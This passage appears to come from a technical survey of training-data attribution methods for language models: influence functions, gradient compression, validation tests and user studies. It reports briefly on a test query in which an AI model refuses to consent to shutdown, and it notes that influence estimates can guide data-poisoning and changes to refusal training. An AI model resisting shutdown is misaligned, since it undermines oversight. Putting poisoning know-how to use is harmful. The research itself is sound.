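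The second assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight and the data have two tokens. The first token has input 1 and output gradient 3, and the second has input 3 and output gradient 1. The weight's gradient is 3 for both tokens, so its average square is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, which gives 9 in this example. For the larger layer, it stores 352 million numbers, 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer.

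Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated attention as fixed. On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the random-sampling method that Koh and Liang used. It was also orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because the older method starts again for each one. The eigenvalue correction may matter less than the example suggests, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that it didn't clearly improve attribution in their GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC.

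### Searching a corpus that is too large

Once the curvature is manageable to compute, most of the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. One way to reduce it is to filter the corpus first. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that favours documents sharing rare words with the query, and computed gradients only for the top 10,000 sequences. This filtering takes little compute, but it discards any sequence that is related to the answer in meaning and not in wording.

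Their other solution, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. The queries' gradients must all fit in memory, so the researchers compressed them into low-rank matrices. At rank 32, each query's gradient for the layer above takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, and the scores hardly change. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than any they found.

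### TrackStar

Compressing the training gradients instead makes it possible to store them and reuse them for queries that nobody has thought of yet. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, do this with a method called TrackStar:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a passage for all the parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, count only the tokens of the answer.
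2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.
3. Compress the result by multiplying it on both sides by random matrices. Each of 16 blocks of the network shrinks to 64 × 64 numbers, which makes 65,536 in total.
4. Correct for curvature, using a matrix estimated from the compressed gradients.
5. Scale the result to length 1.

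The influence score is the dot product of two such lists, one for the passage and one for the query.

The matrix in step 4 is a mixture:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

The first part comes from the queries and the second from the training passages. Many of the test questions shared a template, such as "is located in the following country:", and passages that merely resembled the template tended to rank highly. Including the queries' gradients reduces the weight of what the queries share.

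Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then scored every passage for each of 5,415 factual questions. The index takes 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. Longer lists would probably have worked better for this model, but memory ran out.

To see which steps of the method mattered, they trained the finished model on a retrieved passage for one more update and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. With only the first three steps, the average gain was 0.04 percentage points, and long, irrelevant passages often ranked first because their gradients were large. Scaling the gradients to length 1 raised the gain to 1.95 points, and adding the curvature correction raised it to 2.11. At this scale, normalization improved the ranking far more than the curvature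 correction did.

### Replacing the training gradients

Two methods from 2026 score a training example without using its gradient. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to predict which texts will have similar gradients. It first computes gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, using only the parameters of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning. The encoder then learns to give two texts similar embeddings when their gradients point in similar directions. Scoring a new example then takes one pass through the encoder, which can have as few as 68 million parameters.

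For a target model with 4 billion parameters, the encoder was 35 times faster than LoGra, a method that compresses gradients much as TrackStar does. Another test was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Influcoder scored 0.646 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and LESS, a method that uses LoRA gradients directly, scored 0.659. LESS took 80 minutes, while Influcoder took about two minutes, plus four for setup.

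The same encoder scored 0.544 before this training. Part of the improvement may come from learning to recognize toxic text, since the training data included toxic conversations. Kachler and colleagues also report that performance drops significantly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The encoder can't be more faithful than the gradient similarities it approximates, which leave out the inverse Hessian.

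The other method reverses the roles of the output and the training data. Swapping the training example and the test case leaves the influence formula unchanged, so an example that strongly affects an output should also be strongly affected by training on that output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model and train them for ten steps each, one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then compute the loss on every training example under both copies and rank the examples by the absolute difference.

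DABGO computes gradients over the training data once to estimate the curvature that scales these training steps. Scoring then needs only forward passes, but DABGO must repeat them for every output, whereas TrackStar can reuse its index. Because DABGO's score is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less likely. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia or 2 million tokens of books. On Wikipedia, one training step on the ten top-ranked examples changed the probability of the generated text by an average of 77.7%, compared with 8.8% for ten random examples. Scoring with only the copy that made the text less likely gave an average change of 59.3%.

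| Method | Model in the test | Training data scored | Work for each training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with query batching | Up to 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences | One gradient for each batch of queries |
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters | 365 million passages | One gradient, stored for later queries |
| Influcoder | 1 billion parameters | 10,000 examples | One pass through a small encoder |
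| DABGO | GPT-2-style | 230 million tokens | One gradient during setup, then two forward passes for each output |

Nobody in these studies tried the two 2026 methods on a corpus anywhere near the size of C4.

### Influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether language models repeat their training text or generalize from it. They compared four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were largely unrelated to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was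 about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

Other queries showed the same change. When the researchers replaced a search algorithm's variable names with single letters, a sequence high on the smallest model's list just repeated those letters, while the largest model's list included the same algorithm written in another programming language. In the smallest model, English sequences that influenced an English answer had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the information needed.

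Influence was concentrated, though spread across more than a handful of sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers found no clear case of an ordinary answer copied from one source, although for famous quotations the most influential passages contained the same words.

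They also found an unexpected weakness in the form of sensitivity to phrase order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a training sequence had a significant influence only if a phrase like the first half came before the name. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

These lists are less direct evidence than they look. Many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores are for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The researchers also usually left out sequences whose influence came from a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, though they didn't know whether they were errors or real influences. The consistent trend across four model sizes is stronger evidence of generalization than any single example.

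### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple maths problems in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one and the slope of a line for both. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each answer. They could handle only about 80 queries because all the query gradients had to stay in memory during a single pass through the sample.

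If a model retrieves its answers, documents containing them should rank near the top for influence. The table shows how often the 500 most influential documents included the answer.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The documents that ranked highly for slope problems often explained the method, as a formula or as code. Such documents were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions, and for control questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no reasoning. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten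 times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data overall. They were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures and apply them to new numbers. The correlations between questions are more convincing evidence for this than the lack of answers among the highly ranked documents, because the correlations don't depend on finding an answer. An answer can't rank highly if it is hardly in the sample. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found a complete answer for only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though they found individual steps for 13. For slopes and equations, they found just three steps altogether.

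The models may still have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the fine-tuning data, and the result may not extend to harder reasoning.

### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

All these scores explain the probability of one answer, and most of that answer's tokens may have nothing to do with the behaviour being investigated. Suppose a hostile answer contains 40 tokens of ordinary legal language and 5 that express the hostility. A legal document that raises the log-probability of each legal token by 0.001 gets a score of 0.04. A hostile document that raises the log-probability of each hostile token by 0.005 gets 0.025, so the legal document ranks first.

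*Concept Influence* reports that a fine-tuned model, when asked how to get revenge, recommended violence but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

The paper's alternative is to choose a direction **v** in the model's internal activations that represents the trait, for example by training a simple classifier to detect the trait from those activations. The strength of the trait for an input *x* is then

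f(x) = **v** · a(x)

where *a(x)* is the list of activations at one layer. The method uses the gradient of *f* in place of the gradient of the answer's loss:

score(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With this sign convention, a positive score means more training on example *z* would strengthen the trait. For the revenge question, the method identified data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The paper also derives two approximations that don't require gradients. Projection difference measures how much further the training response lies along **v** than the response the model would have written. The vector filter uses only the training response. If a training response scores 5 on the trait and the model's own response would score 4.8, the filter gives the example 5 and projection difference gives it 0.2. The filter can therefore overrate examples that would teach the model nothing new.

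| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the last two leave out the preparation of the inverse Hessian.

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistaken maths. Another language model then rated how "evil" the fine-tuned models were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers removed the examples with the highest or lowest influence scores, retrained the model and rated it again. Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of only about 1, but training on a small subset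 chosen by influence gave roughly ten times that. The harmless half of the data and the less potent bad examples had apparently masked the effect.

The approximations that need less compute worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the mistaken maths data. A wrong calculation doesn't look evil, so its activations may be a poor guide to the effects of training on it.

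The methods ranked differently on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, including Concept Influence, though a difference of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is small. For openly toxic data, it makes sense to try the vector filter first and keep the gradient methods for harmful examples that look harmless.

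## Checking influential examples

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, so the most direct check is to change the data and retrain. Four tests, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

1. Rerun the attribution with another random seed, ideally on a second model trained the same way, and compare the top-ranked examples.
2. Search the training data for the words in the output, and see whether the influence scores find anything that the search misses.
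3. Retrain on random subsets of the data, and correlate the new outputs with those that the scores predict.
4. Remove or rewrite the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with the same change to random examples.

Scores vary between runs because training starts from random parameters and some methods add their own randomness, such as TRAK's random matrices. Researchers therefore often average the scores from several models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that two sets of scores were usually enough to predict how much averaging would help. Five sets were needed for TRAK scores computed from one image classifier at a time, because those scores varied so much. As with feature attributions, agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

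### Keyword search as a baseline

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks a document highly if it shares many words with the query, especially rare ones. It needs no access to the model, yet it often beats influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues note that TrackStar did worse than BM25 on this task, and that BM25 also beat TracIn in a 2022 test by Ekin Akyürek and others. In a study by Ruis and colleagues, the 500 documents EK-FAC ranked highest included the answer for only 30% to 55% of the factual questions.

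The influence scores could still be right despite these results. If a model has learned a fact from many passages, removing one of them may change nothing. A passage that mentions only Paris may still make "Paris" a more likely answer. BM25 is better for finding a source to cite, but finding out which passages the answer depended on requires retraining the model.

Agreement between methods is also a poor test, because it mostly reflects the information they use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fell into groups based on whether they used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model or shared words. Rankings from different groups had little in common. The study also measured how well one method's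 scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were in the same group.

They advise anyone who first filters a corpus with a faster method to choose one from the same group as the final method. By that standard, Grosse and colleagues took a risk when they applied a TF-IDF filter before EK-FAC.

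### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score along with TRAK, and it has become a standard test of whether attribution scores predict the results of retraining:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
2. Train the model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average its outputs for a test case.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
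4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the average outputs, and average it over many test cases.

A score of 1 means that the sums put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that they are no help.

The three training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) have three two-point subsets. The output is the prediction at *x* = 2. For comparison, the last column shows a score of 1 for (2, 2), which has the same *x* as the test case, and 0 for the others.

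| Subset | Prediction after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of similarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2.00 | −0.46 | 1 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | 3.38 | +0.09 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 6) | 3.80 | +0.37 | 0 |

The influence scores get a perfect 1 on the test, and the similarity scores get −0.87. The test checks only whether the scores put the subsets in the right order and ignores the size of the effects, so the influence scores get a 1 even though they put the first and last subsets only 0.83 apart, when the real gap is 1.80.

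Three subsets are far too few, since a random order would be right one time in six. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, used 100 subsets, several seeds for each and up to 2,000 test cases. The subset size seems to matter less. Park and colleagues found that TRAK did well on mostly the same test images whether the subsets held half or three quarters of the data.

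Adding up scores also assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the subset. If two examples are copies, either may be enough, and the sum of their scores will overstate what the second one adds. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares this additive test with one that uses predictions made for each subset as a whole. For one method, the whole-subset predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outputs of the retrained models, while the summed scores had a correlation of 0.386. A method can therefore do poorly on the additive test because the examples interact, even if it models the interactions well.

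### Noise from retraining

Two training runs on identical data give different models, and this lowers the linear datamodeling score of every method. Vary and colleagues write the effect as

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where *R* is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. They estimated λ for three models. The last two columns apply the formula to a method whose predictions are perfect.

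| Model and data | λ | Highest possible correlation, one run per subset | Highest possible correlation, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Noise can therefore explain a mediocre result on CIFAR-10 but not on GPT-2. EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2 with five runs per subset, even after averaging over ten models. Removing the noise would raise the score only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall comes from the method.

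Vary and colleagues correct for variation between seeds by measuring it with as few as two seeds and subtracting its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets were then as accurate as 96 had been without the correction.

Noise obscures the leave-one-out effect much more, because removing one example changes the loss far less than removing half the data. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would require training 800 models with the example and 800 without it.

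Averaging over seeds can also hide an effect. Suppose the output is always 0.5 without a certain example, but 0.1 or 0.9 equally often with it. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average leave-one-out effect is zero. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs changes, which can reveal such an example. They also show, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models.

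Leave-one-out also misses group effects, as with the duplicated point (3, 6). Removing whole groups and retraining captures these effects, and the resulting changes are large enough to stand out from the noise. They are harder to predict, though, because the straight-line estimate gets less accurate as the group grows.

### Early failures in deep networks

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence estimates could match the results of retraining for a network with 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for larger networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. They removed these training images one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters and compared the changes in loss with the estimates. The table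 gives the rank correlations with and without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

| Network | MNIST, with decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

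The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks. Weight decay improved them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for two of the networks were better without it. Each figure comes from a single test image. For the small network, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and they were considerably lower for training images with only modest influence.

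In a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the correlation still fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width rose from 8 to 50, so approximating the inverse Hessian can't be the only cause.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the standard of comparison was also unreliable. Two more rounds of training on the 1.2 million images, with none removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing a single image could have a measurable effect at that scale, and suggested removing groups instead. The reason for the fragility was still unclear, so *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and the measures used to validate the estimates.

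### What the estimates do approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** the estimate describes a move from the current parameters, but retraining from scratch may end up somewhere else entirely.
- **Proximity gap:** the damping term that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the parameters near their current values.
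- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes anything.
- **Linearization error:** the estimate extrapolates along a straight line.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three gaps were the largest in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues don't count these as mistakes, because they come from comparing the estimate with the wrong quantity. The quantity it does approximate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

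argmin over θ of [ (1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖² ]

θˢ is the parameters when training stopped, *z* is the example to remove and *N* is the number of training examples. *D* is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved from the current one. For a squared loss, it is the squared difference. The first term keeps predictions on the training data close to their current values, the second increases the loss on *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The PBRF therefore gives the model that results from undoing one example's effect while changing everything else as little as possible.

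Suppose training on the three points had stopped early, at a slope of 1.2. Removing (1, 1) and training to the end raises the slope by 0.492, but training to the end with all three points would still raise it by 0.443. The PBRF with λ = 0 raises the slope by 0.015, and the influence estimate is 0.014. If training had reached the minimum loss, the PBRF would give exactly the leave-one-out result for this model.

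Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images, one at a time, from the training data of networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each definition of removal.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
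| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Most randomly chosen images have tiny effects, so noise probably explains part of the poor match with retraining. The match with the PBRF is also weaker when measured by rank correlation, at 0.52 for LeNet. The estimates still match the PBRF much better than they match retraining.

According to Bae and colleagues, the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples and for designing data-poisoning attacks. These uses need a ranking of the examples the present model is most sensitive to. The PBRF can't establish what the model would have been like without some of its data, such as what a language model could have written if its developers had left out one publisher's books. It also can't show that removing the top-ranked examples will change a model's behaviour.

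### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Unrolling methods such as SGD-influence also have errors. Deng and colleagues measured these errors by replaying a training run with one example left out of one step. The replay keeps the same batches in the same order, so it largely avoids noise from random seeds, but the result applies only to that run.

After Deng and colleagues corrected the formula for AdamW, nearly all the remaining error in their test on a small digit classifier came from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move. Rounding and other hardware effects were minor. For examples used near the end of training, when few steps remain for this error to build up, the ranking of examples within a step was nearly perfect even at the highest learning rate.

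Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that needs no retraining. In four tests on digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89, so a user could identify the least trustworthy scores from the original run.

The errors matter when someone uses the scores to choose training data. Scoring examples by looking a few steps ahead during training usually worked at least as well as scoring them over a complete run. The best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001.

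### Recovering a property that researchers removed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models for which they knew what the relevant training data should be. Their procedure resembles planting a shortcut for feature attribution:

1. Choose a grammatical construction or a fact, and filter out the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what is left.
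3. Keep the test cases that only the first model gets right.
4. See how many of the ten most influential sentences for those cases come from the filtered-out set.

The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The experiments on facts also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The methods compared were K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

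Each test case pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking orders training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the wrong one.

| Property | Best influence method | Top-ten sentences with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | K-FAC | Up to 86% | Lower |
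| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | K-FAC | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | K-FAC | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | K-FAC | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | TrackStar | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | Up to 26% | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest. Averaged over all the scored sentences, the influence difference was usually larger for sentences with the property than for those without it. The exceptions were GradSim on words such as "anymore" and both GradSim and K-FAC on reflexives.

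BM25's poor result on facts is partly due to the test. If the paired sentences place Paris in France and in Germany, subtracting one score from the other cancels out "Paris" and leaves only "France" and "Germany". A sentence that also mentions Paris then gets no extra credit for it. BM25 did much better when ranking by the correct sentence alone, so this result doesn't contradict its earlier success.

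Outside such experiments, users rarely have a matching wrong sentence to compare with the correct one. Ranking training examples by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" sentences, questions and facts, but the comparison was essential for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

Many top-ranked sentences without the exact property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

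The results are stronger for grammar than for facts. For words such as "anymore", filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. Filtering out facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 facts to test in Common Corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. The models had evidently learned most facts from sentences that the filter missed or from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one seed, so small differences between the methods could be noise.

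### Removing or rewriting the top-ranked examples

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction the rule governs. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence, set aside those that directly showed the phenomenon, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order.

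Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop appeared for all 15 phenomena in all five models and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

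The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences ranked highest for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences removed were chosen for a different phenomenon.

This is strong evidence that the ranking as a whole identified sentences the models needed, but it doesn't validate the score of any one sentence. The largest drops were generally on phenomena the models had never learned well, including one on which their accuracy was only 31% before any removal.

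In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues found deletion much less effective. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to identify the training examples that should encourage this behaviour most ("helpful") and least ("harmful"). They then deleted 2.5% of the data, counted it twice, or rewrote its responses but not its instructions.

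Deleting training examples or counting them twice had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses as refusals consistently made the model decline more often, and rewriting them as answers had the opposite effect. Both rewrites worked much better on examples with extreme influence scores than on random ones.

They repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2-7B. The table shows its results on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better. The model scored 0.841 with unchanged data.

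| Change to the examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Counting the "helpful" examples twice made the model slightly less safe, and counting the "harmful" ones twice made it slightly safer, the reverse of what the scores predict. Rewriting "helpful" examples to comply did far more damage than rewriting random ones. On another test, with harmful jailbreak prompts, however, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage, with a score of 0.346 compared with 0.334 for the "helpful" ones. Rewriting "helpful" examples to refuse raised the jailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

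Both studies changed about 2.5% of the data, so the amount doesn't explain why deletion worked in one and not in the other. A likelier reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues started from models that may already have learned to refuse. Rewriting also tests a different claim from deletion. It shows that an example is useful for changing the model's behaviour, but not that the original example caused the existing behaviour.

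## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who reads it. An engineer may want to predict a model's outputs or find its faults. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and an applicant who was refused a loan may want to understand or contest the decision. Evidence that an explanation helps one of these people doesn't show that it helps the others.

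### Predicting a model's outputs

A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

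The students took two kinds of test:

- **Forward test:** they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added, and made the predictions again.
- **Counterfactual test:** they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

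The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs well just by guessing the true answer. Before seeing explanations, they predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for personal records. The table shows how explanations changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
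| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Steps to an input with the opposite output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| A similar prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on personal records was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same responses by type of test, prototypes also had a significant gain, of 9.5 points on the counterfactual test. The two analyses contain 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance alone, so both results need to be replicated. The intervals are also wide enough that the other methods may have useful effects that went undetected.

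The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether a student then answered correctly, so a survey of user satisfaction is a poor substitute for a prediction test. On personal records, the combined explanation had the second-highest rating, 5.1, but hardly improved accuracy.

Researchers sometimes save money by having a language model take simulatability tests in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can answer without using the explanation, so a high score may be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

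### Finding a fault that nobody has named

Debugging is harder than prediction when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested whether people could find them. Each shortcut (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) appeared with one class in the training data. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class.

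In the user study, 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw a SmoothGrad map, a list of influential training examples, the results of TCAV or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

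| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

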